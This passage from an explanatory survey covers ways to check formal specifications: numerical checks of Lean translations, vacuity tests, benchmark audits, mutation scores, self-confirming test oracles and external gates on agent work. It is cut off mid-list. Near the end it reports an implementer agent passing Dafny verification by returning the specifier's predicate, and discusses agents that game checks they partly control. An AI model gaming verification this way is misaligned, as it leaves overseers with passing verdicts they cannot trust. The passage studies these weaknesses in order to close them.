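where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers. At s = 1/2, both sides equal π. If a translation introduced a minus sign on the right, that side would be −π, and the check would fail. The program reads the formula from the Lean text and uses a standard numerical library to calculate each side. It can't evaluate every kind of statement, and it can miss an error at an isolated point that it doesn't sample.

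This check compares the formal text with mathematical fact, not with the original words. If the original is true and the translation is false, the translation must be wrong. But a true translation can still be unfaithful, for example if it covers only positive numbers when the original covers all numbers. The check can also find mistakes in the original. One problem from another dataset included the false claim that a single constant C bounds the error of a certain approximation. For the function eᶻ, the claim implies that |z| ≤ C|z|² for all small z, so C would have to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches 0. The Lean version translated the claim faithfully, and every model-based method in the comparison accepted it. Only the numerical check flagged it.

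Mei and Douglas compared their method with others on 471 statements from their own project, some of which they had altered to be wrong. The figures for their method and for GPT-5.5 as a single judge were:

| | Combined method | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted statements | 105 | 178 |
| Wrong statements among those accepted | 5 (4.8%) | 28 (15.7%) |
| Correct statements flagged, out of 182 | 82 (45.1%) | 32 (17.6%) |
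| Total statements flagged for review | 366 | 293 |

If people review everything that a method flags, the combined method requires 73 more reviews than GPT-5.5 alone and catches 23 more errors, or about three extra reviews per extra error. However, 61% of these statements were wrong, and one would hope for far fewer errors in a finished library. If only 50 of 1,000 statements were wrong, and both methods caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as before, the combined method would flag about 477 statements and miss about one error, while GPT-5.5 alone would flag about 212 and miss about five. Each additional error caught would then take around 66 more reviews. This could be worthwhile for a library that thousands of later proofs will use, but probably not for a first draft.

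Mei and Douglas reduce the work by having AI agents fix simple problems and analyse the difficult ones before a person sees them. They also found that some apparent false alarms were real defects. In *Beyond Compilation*, a dataset of 400 graduate-level problems, their method flagged 61 statements that were labelled "correct" but turned out to be defective. The numerical check was especially dependable there, as all 41 of the statements it flagged that were labelled "correct" had real defects. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with numerical failures.

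Few software requests can be checked this way. A formula for the gamma function is true or false regardless of what its author wanted, but "delete no file without approval" is an instruction, so no calculation can show that a formal version of it is false. The closest substitute is a set of examples for which the user has said what should happen.

### Formalising the request in two languages

Another way to check a formalisation without a reference is to formalise the request several times and see which versions agree. However, models often repeat the same mistake. When Dai and colleagues asked for the last position at which a list's value is lower than the one before it, versions that accept −1 for any list outnumbered faithful ones by eight to five, so a vote would have chosen the wrong version.

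Dai and colleagues try to break up such shared errors by making the model express the request in two formal languages that they call contrapuntal. The method works as follows:

1. A model writes ten ordinary formal specifications of the request, called seeds.
2. A program cuts the seeds into fragments and turns the fragments into the building blocks of two new languages. Both languages can express every seed, but never with the same structure.
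3. The model formalises the request ten times in each language.
4. A solver compares the results. The system accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one from the other language.

For example, let p be "the list drops somewhere" and q be "the answer is the position of a drop", and let the seeds be "if p, then q" and "p and q". The first language has the blocks "if p, then __", "p and __" and "q". The second has "if __, then __", "__ and __", "p" and "q". Writing "if p, then q" takes two blocks in the first language and three in the second, so the two versions have different structures and the model can't just copy one across. Adding the block "if __, then q" to the second language would let the model copy the structure, because it could then use two blocks there as well.

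In the list-drop task, both languages contained fragments from the faithful seeds that allow −1 only when the list never drops. The model used these fragments in both, and the solver matched the resulting specifications. The faithful version was chosen even though it had lost the vote.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on two collections of programming problems, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench, with three model settings. They counted a specification as correct if it allowed the known right outputs and rejected the wrong outputs of a set of buggy programs, which is a weaker test than a proof that the specification is faithful. The method raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by a relative 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with the best of the alternatives, which included voting and a round trip through English. Even by the more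 lenient of their two standards, between 19% and 50% of the accepted specifications were still wrong, depending on the model and the collection.

The method also leaves most tasks unresolved. It accepted at least one specification for only 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. But the model's first attempts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, so voting must often have accepted wrong ones. When a task is left unresolved, a person has to spend some time on it, but accepting a wrong specification is worse because a faulty program could then be certified.

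Writing specifications in different languages reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. On HumanEval+, 25% of pairs of wrong specifications contained the same error when both were in one ordinary language, compared with 22% when one was in each of the two contrapuntal languages. On LiveCodeBench, the figure fell from 10% to 6%. Both contrapuntal languages come from the same seeds, so if every seed is based on a misreading of the request, the specifications in both languages may well be too.

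Disagreement between the languages can also reveal that a request is ambiguous. One task is to check whether a second word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside a first word. (The rotations of "abc" are "abc", "bca" and "cab".) The task doesn't specify the answer when the second word is empty. Of 22 valid specifications in the ordinary language, 13 required "true" for the words "abc" and "", and only two belonged to the main group that required "false". In one contrapuntal language, eight out of ten required "false", and in the other all ten required "true". A vote in the ordinary language would have chosen "true" and hidden the ambiguity, but the conflict between the two contrapuntal languages shows the need to ask the user what the answer should be when the second word is empty.

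## Testing whether a specification rules anything out

A specification can seem to match the original wording and still rule out nothing that matters. Suppose a server must satisfy "every request is eventually answered", and engineers check this in a simulation where no request ever arrives. The server passes, but it would also pass if the requirement were "every request is eventually lost". The model checker reports only that the requirement holds, so the engineers may believe they have verified the answering code even though it never ran.

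### Swapping out parts of a formula

A system satisfies a specification vacuously if some part of the specification could be replaced with anything else and the system would still pass. In the simulation, that part is "eventually answered".

Nobody can try every replacement, but Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi showed in 1999 that it is enough to try the one that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, because a system that passes with that one would pass with any other. The hardest replacement depends on the part's polarity, which is positive if the part is under an even number of negations and negative if the number is odd. Making a positive part true can only make the formula easier to satisfy, so its hardest replacement is "false", while a negative part's is "true".

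The server's requirement has this form:

Always: if there is a request, then eventually there is an answer.

"If A, then B" means "not A, or B". The request therefore stands under one negation and is negative, while "eventually there is an answer" stands under none and is positive. This gives two checks:

- With "false" in place of "eventually there is an answer", the formula means that no request ever arrives. A system that satisfies it passes the original requirement whatever it does about answers.
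- With "true" in place of the request, the formula becomes "always: eventually there is an answer". A system that sends out an answer every second, whether or not anyone asked, satisfies it, so requests play no role in its pass.

The simulated server satisfies the first of these formulas, so it passes vacuously. A server that receives a few requests, answers them and then sends nothing more satisfies neither, so its pass depends on both parts of the requirement. The model checker that verified the original requirement can also run both checks. If the check for "no request ever arrives" fails, the model checker produces a run that contains a request. Because the original requirement holds, that run also contains an answer, and an engineer can read it as an example of how the requirement is met.

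This shortcut replaces one occurrence of a part at a time. If a part occurs more than once and we replace every occurrence together, there may be no single hardest replacement. For example, "if the alarm is on, it is still on a moment later" refers twice to the alarm being on. The sentence holds if we replace both references with "true" or both with "false", but it fails if the replacement switches between the two over time. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, therefore replaces the part with a new variable and requires the formula to hold however that variable changes.

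Vacuous passes are common. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, who developed automatic vacuity checks in the 1990s, reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They said such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment. Without the extra check, even these specialists would have counted these passes as successes. The figure comes from one group's experience with hardware, so it may not carry over to software or to specifications that language models write.

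### Idle parts that need no system to show themselves

Some specifications have an idle part whatever system they describe. Fisman and colleagues give an example with two clauses:

- Whenever the system is busy, it eventually grants access.
- Whenever the system is not busy, it eventually grants access.

Together these mean that the system always eventually grants access. "Busy" plays no role, because any other condition in its place would give the same result. Fisman and colleagues call such a specification inherently vacuous. In symbols, a formula φ is inherently vacuous if it has a part ψ such that

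φ is equivalent to: for every x, φ with x in place of ψ

This can reveal a problem before anyone has built the system, which is especially useful if software will generate the system from the specification.

Another natural definition is that a specification is inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Fisman and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the first definition, even though it allows the idle part to differ from one system to the next. Suppose that no part of the specification is idle in every system that satisfies it. Then each part matters in at least one such system. These systems can be combined into one that can start out as any of them. The combined system satisfies the specification because each of its components does, and it does so non-vacuously because every part matters in at least one component.

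The proof relies on systems that can behave in more than one way. If each system had only one possible run, "p or q" would be a counterexample. Any run that satisfies this formula makes at least one of p and q true at the start, so the other doesn't affect whether that run satisfies it, even though both matter in general.

To test whether a part ψ of a specification φ is idle, a program searches for a run that satisfies φ but not φ with a new variable in place of ψ. If no such run exists, ψ is idle. The search has no higher computational complexity than checking that a specification doesn't contradict itself, which engineers do anyway.

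An inherently vacuous specification may still be faithful, since the author may have said something simple in a long-winded way. But an author who distinguishes busy from not busy probably wanted different behaviour in the two cases, such as immediate access when the system is free. When the test finds inherent vacuity, it is therefore best to ask the author what they intended.

### Theorems with contradictory assumptions

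A theorem whose assumptions nothing satisfies is vacuously true, like a requirement about requests in a system that never receives one. For example, a proof that assumes both "x is less than 0" and "x is greater than 0" can reach any conclusion about x.

Contradictory assumptions can be hard to see. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an olympiad problem about an infinite repeating word with minimal period N, the shortest nonzero shift that leaves the word unchanged. An early Lean version in the benchmark CombiBench required that no natural number smaller than N be a period. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and shifting a word by 0 always leaves it unchanged. No word satisfies the assumption, so a few lines of Lean "solve" the problem without using anything about words. The fix is to require that no number strictly between 0 and N be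 a period.

A program can look for these faults by trying to prove "false" from the assumptions alone. If it succeeds, the kernel has checked that the assumptions contradict each other. If it fails, they may still be contradictory, because the program relies on simple methods such as linear arithmetic and can miss deeper contradictions. An example that satisfies all the assumptions would show that they are consistent.

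Mei and Douglas use a second test, which requires a finished proof. They apply the same replacement idea to the theorem's conclusion, substituting an opaque proposition about which Lean has no information, and check whether the old proof still compiles. A normal proof breaks, because its steps lead to the original conclusion. If the proof still compiles, it would prove anything, and the most likely reason is that the assumptions contradict each other. The test can expose a contradiction of any depth, as long as the proof uses it.

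Mei and Douglas added this test after a case in their translation of NIST's reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. The passage concerns the points where the Fresnel integral C(z), a function used in optics, equals 0. Infinitely many of these zeros have positive real and imaginary parts, and the reference work lists them by distance from 0. The Lean version assumed that the list contains all of them, but in order of increasing real part.

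No list can satisfy both assumptions. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so if x + iy is a zero, y + ix is too. The reference work's formula puts the hundredth zero near 20 + 0.07i, so another lies near 0.07 + 20i. Further along, the imaginary parts shrink toward 0, and so do the real parts of the mirror images. Whichever zero comes first on the list, some other zero has a smaller real part. The list must include that zero, but the ordering doesn't allow it to come after the first.

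Only the vacuity check flagged this statement. Its back-translation passed as faithful, it passed every other method in Mei and Douglas's comparison, and its proof compiled. To catch the error by comparing texts, a reader would have to notice that "increasing real part" had replaced "increasing absolute value" and know enough about the zeros to see why it matters.

On three other collections of statements, Mei and Douglas's vacuity checks raised 39 flags, of which 21 were false alarms. Most of these false alarms are weak evidence about the opaque-goal test, because two of the collections had no finished proofs for it to use. On those two, the checks looked only for conclusions that Lean can prove in one trivial step, which many legitimate statements have. The opaque-goal test can also raise false alarms, for example on a theorem meant to show that certain assumptions are impossible.

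### Requirements that no program can meet

A set of requirements can also rule out everything, including correct programs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 software projects in Lean. AI agents must write the code and prove that it meets 2,705 specifications. An agent that can't meet a specification may instead submit a proof that no program can. It can also prove that several specifications conflict even though each can be met alone. When the benchmark supplies the code, the agent can prove that this code breaks a specification.

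One conflict concerned Base64, a way to write binary data as text. A specification required the decoder to accept "=" as padding. Another required it to reject every character with a code between 57 (the code of "9") and 65 (the code of "A"). The code of "=" is 61, so no decoder could satisfy both. Human reviewers had missed the conflict, but once an agent had found it, proving it required only the fact that 61 is between 57 and 65. The repair excludes "=" from the rejected range.

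Other faults came from missing assumptions. Three specifications required the combination of two bit strings to have the same length as the first. This fails whenever the second string is shorter, because the code combines the strings position by position and stops at the end of the shorter one. The repaired versions apply only to strings of equal length. Ye and colleagues then proved that the repaired specifications hold for the supplied code, which is better evidence than finding that the old counterexample no longer works. This check was warranted because their first repair of a related group of specifications was also wrong.

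These proofs exposed 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 projects, including 16 in a single project. That is only 1.4% of the final number of specifications, but the count excludes faults in projects that Ye and colleagues audited and then left out because they could not bring them up to standard. They acknowledge that the method can't show that the remaining specifications are correct or complete. If a specification is too weak, an agent can satisfy it and will have no fault to report.

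### An audit of five Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used benchmarks for AI theorem provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. Some checks look for contradictory assumptions or for numbers that make a statement false. Others look for expressions with a surprising meaning in Lean, where dividing by 0 gives 0, the square root of a negative number is 0, and subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0.

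A FormalMATH problem shows how the last of these rules can make a true claim false. The problem compares the set M of numbers of the form a² + 1 with the set N of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The second expression equals (b − 2)² + 1, so N contains everything in M and also the number 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers, for which b² − 4b is 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, so the second expression gives 5 for all three values instead of 2, 1 and 2. N therefore loses 1 and 2, and M no longer lies inside N because M contains 2.

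The audit produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate. Neither number is an error rate, because one flawed problem can be counted many times. The audit counted each of the 13 versions of the five benchmarks separately, and two of the miniF2F versions contain the same statements, divided differently into training and test sets. A statement can also trigger several checks.

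Most findings are only warnings. For instance, a check on division reports any division where it can't prove that the divisor isn't 0, but the proof may depend on information the check doesn't use, such as a variable's type. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, they judged 42 to be real problems and 13 to be false alarms. Half of the certified findings appear to be axioms in ProverBench, 199 in all. An axiom in a benchmark file is a loophole because a prover can cite it without proving it, but its presence doesn't show that the problem is false or vacuous.

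The audit may also have undercounted the faults, because these checks don't compare a statement with the original problem. An olympiad problem in miniF2F requires a proof of an inequality and the cases where the two sides are equal. Several versions leave out the equality cases. The remaining statement is true and useful and has no unused parts, so no automatic check would flag it.

These faults can both raise and lower the scores of AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that they had proved defective. Two small provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, had solved none of the originals, which were impossible to prove, but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. The impossible problems had therefore made the provers look worse than they were, though the sample is too small and too deliberately chosen to show by how much.

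Weak statements have the opposite effect. One textbook exercise is to prove that any group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version requires only that p be a number, so a prover can choose p = 1, for which the subgroup contains a single element and is trivially normal. Pass rates fell when Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested provers on a corrected version of ProofNet, with weakened statements like this one repaired. The two effects can partly cancel out in a benchmark's overall score, making it look plausible despite the faulty statements. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable, because versions of a benchmark come to differ and authors often don't say which one they used.

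A surprisingly short proof can be a sign that a formal statement doesn't capture the intended question. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 from a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than the question Erdős had in mind, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

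### Measuring strength with mutants

Vacuity checks find parts of a specification that don't affect whether a program passes, but they don't find requirements that the author forgot to include. For example, a sorting specification might require only increasing order, meaning that for any positions i < j in the output, the item at i is at most the item at j. A vacuity check catches a program that always returns an empty list, because there are no items to compare and the program would still pass if "false" replaced the comparison. It doesn't catch a program that always returns 1, 2. That output has two items to compare, so every part of the specification affects whether the program passes, but the output is still wrong for almost every input.

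A more direct test is to give the specification wrong work and see whether it notices. A mutant is a deliberately altered output, program or specification, such as the do-nothing resizing code that Ma and colleagues put into a library. For a specification, the mutation score is

number of wrong outputs rejected / number of wrong outputs tried

Lahiri recommends this measure partly because it requires only some inputs with their correct outputs, so an author can use it before any program exists. If a specification contains phrases like "for every x" that a computer can't directly run, a solver can often decide whether the specification holds for one input and output.

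The contract for finding the common elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled strong, has two clauses:

- If x is in the result, then x is in both lists.
- No value occurs twice in the result.

Suppose the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4. The right result contains only 2 and 3, and the contract allows them in either order. Ignoring order and repeats, the numbers 1 to 4 give 16 possible results, 15 of them wrong. The contract accepts three of the wrong ones: the empty list, 2 alone and 3 alone. It rejects the other 12, for a score of 80%.

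The repair changes one symbol in the first clause, from `==>` ("only if") to `<==>` ("exactly if"), so that x is in the result exactly if it is in both lists. The contract then also rejects the three short results, because each leaves out a shared number, and the score rises to 100%.

A score of 80% sounds respectable for a contract that an empty list satisfies, and a different choice of wrong outputs would have given a very different score:

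| Wrong outputs tried | Rejected before the repair | Rejected after |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 wrong choices from 1 to 4 | 12 (80%) | 15 (100%) |
| The 3 that only leave numbers out | 0 (0%) | 3 (100%) |
| The 3 that only add numbers | 3 (100%) | 3 (100%) |

If we chose results from the numbers 1 to 10 instead, the original contract would reject 1,020 of the 1,023 wrong choices, or 99.7%. It would have the same flaw, but random outputs would seldom expose it. The accepted outputs matter more than the percentage, because an author who sees the empty list among them knows at once what to fix.

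Lahiri reports that this kind of test, run across a collection of specifications, found three that people had labelled wrongly and two with copying errors. The test is automatic, so it is easy to repeat and avoids the mistakes people make when they are tired or assume that a familiar-looking contract says the usual thing.

### A specification that rejects the right answer

A specification that rejects everything gets a mutation score of 100%, so authors also need to check that their specification accepts outputs they know to be right.

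Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, found a flaw in a specification written by Claude 4.5 Opus. The task is to return the longest string in a list, or the first one if several are tied. To express "first", the specification requires that wherever the result occurs in the list, no string of maximum length comes before it.

The specification works for the list "a", "b", where the right result is "a". Counting from 0, "a" is at position 0, and the longest strings are at positions 0 and 1. The specification fails for the list "a", "a", where the result "a" and the longest strings both occur at positions 0 and 1. It has to hold for every pair of positions, including position 1 for the result and position 0 for a longest string, so it requires 1 ≤ 0. No output can satisfy this, including the correct one.

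The repair is to require that the result occur at some position no later than that of any longest string, rather than requiring this of every position where the result occurs. The faulty version fails only when the correct result appears more than once in the list, so a test suite needs at least one such list.

Yang and colleagues looked for both kinds of fault in specifications that six language models wrote for 164 programming problems. For each problem they had hundreds of right outputs and ten wrong ones. They made the wrong ones by altering a correct program, for example by swapping plus and minus or asking a language model to insert a subtle bug, and recording an output that differed from the right one. Another language model then tried to prove in the proof assistant Rocq that the specification accepted each output.

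If the model proves that a specification accepts a wrong output, the specification is too weak. Failing to prove that it accepts a right output is less conclusive, because the specification may be too strong or the proof may be too difficult. Difficulty is an important possibility here, since the best prover in the study could confirm all the right outputs for only 50 of the 164 specifications that human experts had written and reviewed.

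### When mutants do not resemble real mistakes

Language models wrote 107 specifications that accepted the right outputs in every test. All 107 also rejected the wrong outputs. Yang and colleagues conclude that, at least for simple programs, specifications that accept every right output on a varied set of tests are usually also strict enough to reject wrong ones.

That may be true, but the mutants may also have been too easy to reject. Swapping plus and minus often changes an answer so much that even a loose specification will reject it. The procedure could also miss acceptances, because the model first judged whether the specification accepted a wrong output and attempted a proof only if its answer was yes. A mistaken "no" therefore counted as a rejection.

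Lahiri says that mutated outputs should reflect the errors that people and AI systems actually make. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) try to produce such errors by asking a language model to replace one line of a correct program with a plausible mistake, such as a wrong condition or a forgotten update. They keep the resulting mutant only if it passes at least one test and fails at least one, because a mutant that passes every test may not be faulty and one that fails every test is often too broken to be informative. They also discard mutants that pass and fail the same tests as another mutant.

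They use the mutants to judge assertions inside a program. One of their example programs merges overlapping intervals, which it must first sort by starting point. A faulty version sorts them by end point, so it leaves the intervals 10–20 and 1–100 in that order and merges them into 10–100 instead of 1–100. The assertion "the number of intervals is at least 0" holds in both versions, so it is worthless. "The starting points are in increasing order" holds in the correct version and fails in the faulty one. "No two intervals overlap" would be too strong at this point, because the program hasn't merged them yet.

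Le-Anh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, wrote assertions that ran about 90% of the time. But it scored only 63% on whether its assertions held in correct programs, and 26% on whether they rejected mutants. Training on assertions that had passed both tests improved the mutant score of models in this family by up to 358%. They also built a benchmark that includes faulty programs people had submitted to programming contests. Using real submissions avoids the question of whether mutants are realistic, but contest entrants may make different mistakes from an AI agent searching for anything a checker will accept.

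A mutation score also depends on someone knowing which outputs are wrong. Given the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, the repaired common-elements contract rejects the result 2, 2 because it forbids repeats. In a sample dialogue that Lahiri describes, the user rejects this result too. But someone comparing two stock lists to see how many items match would want both copies of 2. For that person, the contract rejects the right answer, and a score based on the first user's reading would count the rejection as a success.

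## Finding criteria that confirm themselves

A mutation score needs right and wrong outputs from a source other than the program under test. Many everyday checks have no such source and compare a program's result with an expected value that the same program helped produce.

### A fault that moves both sides

Suppose a shop's program has a function `total`, which adds up an order including 20% sales tax. It uses another function, `with_tax`, for the price of each item. A programmer writes this test:

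```
order = [100, 50]
expected = with_tax(100) + with_tax(50)
assert total(order) == expected
```

Both sides equal 180, so the test passes. Then someone mistypes the tax rate as 2%. Both sides become 153, and the test still passes. No choice of prices would reveal the mistake. In general, suppose a check requires the ratio of a result m to an expected value e to be close to 1. If a fault multiplies both by k, the check compares

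km / ke = m / e

and reaches the same verdict as before. Here k is 0.85.

This test is self-confirming because the code it judges also produces the standard for passing. It is not vacuous, however. The order has two items, so the comparison runs, and replacing either side with another number makes the test fail. A vacuity check would therefore report that every part of the test matters. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, compared this kind of fault with published definitions of vacuity and found that such a test counts as healthy under all of them.

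The test can still catch some faults. If `total` skipped the last item, the result would be 120 instead of 180, and the test would fail. It misses only faults in `with_tax`, because both sides of the comparison call it. Replacing `expected` with the number 180 would catch those too.

### Experiments on an air traffic simulator

A test's oracle is the part that decides whether a result is right. Canedo examined the oracles in 12 test suites for an air traffic control simulator. One suite covered holding patterns, the racetrack-shaped loops that aircraft fly while waiting to land. The loop should be twice as wide as the aircraft's turning radius, and the test allowed an error of 6%. But the test calculated the radius with the simulator's own function, using the aircraft's actual speed in the simulation.

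One mutant lowered the holding speed from 230 to 200 knots. The turning radius depends on the square of the speed, so the loop shrank to (200/230)², or about 76%, of its proper width. The expected width shrank by the same factor, so the test still passed. The suite had also passed after each of 29 changes to the simulator's core in a month.

Canedo calls an expected value "specification-anchored" if it comes from constants, published procedures or other values fixed outside the code under test, and "state-anchored" if it comes from that code, even indirectly. The code can influence a check by four routes:

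- **The expected value:** the test calls the simulator's turning-radius function.
- **The tolerance:** a test might allow a larger error when the simulator reports a larger loop. Canedo found no actual case of this.
- **A condition:** the test calculates the right width for whatever speed the aircraft happens to be flying.
- **The set-up:** the test uses the simulator's radius to decide where the aircraft starts.

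To measure the cost, Canedo closed these routes in the holding-pattern suite and ran the same 46 mutants each time:

| Version of the suite | Mutants caught |
|---|---|
| Original | 12 |
| Calculates the expected radius without the simulator's function | 13 |
| Also sets up the scenario without it | 13 |
| Also uses the published holding speed for the altitude | 21 |

The last version contains no new assertions. It catches eight more mutants only because the speed now comes from US aviation rules.

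Canedo also deliberately weakened a healthy test suite. The simulator keeps an aircraft eligible for an approach for four seconds if the signal briefly drops out. The original test counted those seconds itself and caught 18 of 19 mutants. When Canedo changed it to read the simulator's own timer, it caught 14. A reviewer might well approve that change because it seems to remove duplicated work.

Whether a check confirms itself also depends on what it is meant to test. Another test requires a terrain alert to be on exactly when the aircraft's vertical speed is negative, and it reads that speed from the simulator. Canedo replaced this reading with an independent expectation. With mutants only in the alert code, both versions caught 21 of 57. With mutants also in the code that calculates vertical speed, the original caught 39 of 121 and the new version caught 42, with all three extra mutants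 in the vertical-speed code.

These are small numbers from one simulator, whose author also designed the study. The eight extra mutants in the holding-pattern suite all made the same three tests fail, so they may amount to one fault counted eight times. The two sides cancel by algebra, whatever the counts, but the counts do affect any estimate of how often this matters in practice. Canedo found six state-anchored values in 3 of the 12 suites. Repairing all six recovered 12 mutants, and two of the values accounted for 11 of those. The other four did little damage, for example because the value only fed a very loose limit.

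A check based on logs can also confirm itself. When two simulated aircraft are about to collide, the simulator should tell one to climb and the other to descend. A later step in the code changed the instruction to "climb" for any aircraft on its final approach, so two aircraft on approach could both be told to climb. The log of 147 such events showed opposite instructions every time because it recorded them before that step. Canedo found the defect by writing a test of the instructions the aircraft actually received.

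### Tracing an expected value and trying to move it

Canedo's experiments suggest a general procedure:

1. State what the check is supposed to judge, such as a function, a whole program or an AI agent's work.
2. List everything the check relies on besides the result, including tolerances, conditions and set-up, and trace each value to its source.
3. If a source lies inside the thing under judgement, introduce a fault there. Record the result and the expected value before and after.
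4. If the two move together and the check passes, take the expected value from a source that the fault can't reach. Then confirm that the check fails.

It is important to record both values, because a check can pass after an injected fault for several reasons:

| Result | Expected value | Check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Passes | The fault had no effect on this test |
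| Changes | Same | Passes | The check is too weak |
| Changes | Changes with it | Passes | The check is self-confirming |
| Changes | Same | Fails | The check detects this fault |

Software can do part of the tracing by following which functions call which, but someone still has to read each check to judge whether a shared value affects the verdict.

Researchers on test quality have published a simpler rule, that an expected value should be a constant rather than something the test computes. Canedo's repair breaks this rule, because the repaired test computes the turning radius from published constants. A constant can also be self-confirming. Suppose the shop's programmer runs the faulty program, sees 153 and pastes that number into the test. The test would then require the wrong answer, but it would look healthy because it would fail when another fault was injected. The problem can be found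 only by checking where the 153 came from.

### Specifications copied from code

A language model that reads a program before writing its specification can make the same mistake. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 human-written C programs from programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models received the requirement and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal contract for it. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the contract. If the contract is faithful to the requirement, the proof should fail for a wrong program.

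For each model, Wang and colleagues classified the contracts for only about a quarter of the wrong programs as faithful. Most of the other contracts were invalid or failed verification for some other reason. But across the three models, 185 contracts let a wrong program pass. Wang and colleagues classified 74 of these as too weak to expose the error and 111 as "misled", meaning that the contract described what the faulty program did. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, 27 of the 33 contracts that let a wrong program pass were misled.

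The 185 passes are about 7% of the attempts on wrong programs, but the models' contracts for correct programs passed only 18% of the time. So if half of all programs were wrong, about 27% of the programs that passed would be wrong.

Choosing contracts by whether they pass verification encourages copying from the code. One task is to count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure that starts as a single cell and grows by a ring of cells at each step. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a contract that required the result to equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the verifier proved it at once. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the count step by step, as the requirement did, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof. The copied contract happened to be right, but if the program had contained n + 1 instead of n − 1, a copied contract would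 have passed just as easily.

Across all the correct programs, contracts written from the code alone passed 23% of the time, more often than contracts written from both the code and the requirement. A developer who judged the two methods by pass rate would therefore choose the one that leaves out the requirement.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two sources. In their improved method, a model first works out the contract from the requirement alone, then sees the code and revises the contract using the verifier's feedback. This raised the share of wrong programs with a faithful contract from 25% to 29%. For GPT-5.5, though, the revision stage reduced the number of faithful contracts from 256 to 251. When a proof fails, the contract or the program could be wrong, but the model can change only the contract.

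The classifications are approximate. Wang and colleagues assigned them automatically by running each contract on up to 40 test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgements. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so current models may do better with it on.

### Two agents that check each other

Having separate AI agents write the specification and the program seems to solve the problem. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried this with the entry criteria of clinical trials, such as limits on age or body mass index. One agent, the specifier, turned the criteria into a Dafny predicate called `MatchSpec`. Another, the implementer, wrote a program to decide whether a patient was eligible, and Dafny checked that the program's result always matched the predicate's.

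In the first version, both agents received the same list of facts that software had extracted from the text. Any error in the list would have gone into both the specification and the program, and the program would still have passed Dafny's check. The programs passed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, and the specifications rejected every mutant, but neither result would have revealed such an error.

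Maji then had each agent read the original text for itself. The implementer saw the names and types of the variables in the specification but not its thresholds. Agreement on 96 documents was much lower. One of the programs that passed contained no criteria of its own and simply returned the value of `MatchSpec`. The table gives the agreement rates before and after Maji removed that case:

| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement before | Agreement after |
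|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 34.4% |

The shortcut made little difference here, since it occurred once in 361 usable attempts. An agent trained to make Dafny accept its programs would have an incentive to use it every time. Maji's audit checks only for a direct call to `MatchSpec`, so it could miss a less obvious version. The specifier can have Dafny block the direct call by declaring the predicate as `ghost`, which allows the predicate in contracts but not in code that runs.

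Sharing the extracted facts had a much larger effect than the shortcut. Agreement was 96% with a shared list of facts and at most 59% without one, although the two experiments used different numbers of documents. Low agreement doesn't measure error either, because Maji had no correct answers to compare with. Maji also told the specifier to read literally and the implementer to consider what the trial's designers intended, and two careful people with those instructions would sometimes disagree too. Agreement also fell as the number of conditions grew. When GPT-4.1-mini was both specifier and implementer, it agreed with itself on 79% of documents with one to three conditions but only 15% of those with eight or more.

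### Judging a system by its own account

According to *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a step in the most widely used agent frameworks ends when the agent reports that it has finished. The paper proposes that each step should end only when a separate program, called a gate, accepts the work. The agent can't edit the gate, and a log records every verdict. The paper proves that this system never marks a task as done without a passing verdict for each step, whatever the agent reports.

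The proof doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Suppose a check on a subject s has the form Q(f(s)), where f reads off some property of s and Q is the criterion. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the check "self-attested" if s controls f(s), and they found three such checks in their own software:

- Every passing verdict had to include a reason. The software tested for an empty reason by calling a text-trimming method that belonged to the reason itself. A specially made reason could be empty and still return "looks-fine".
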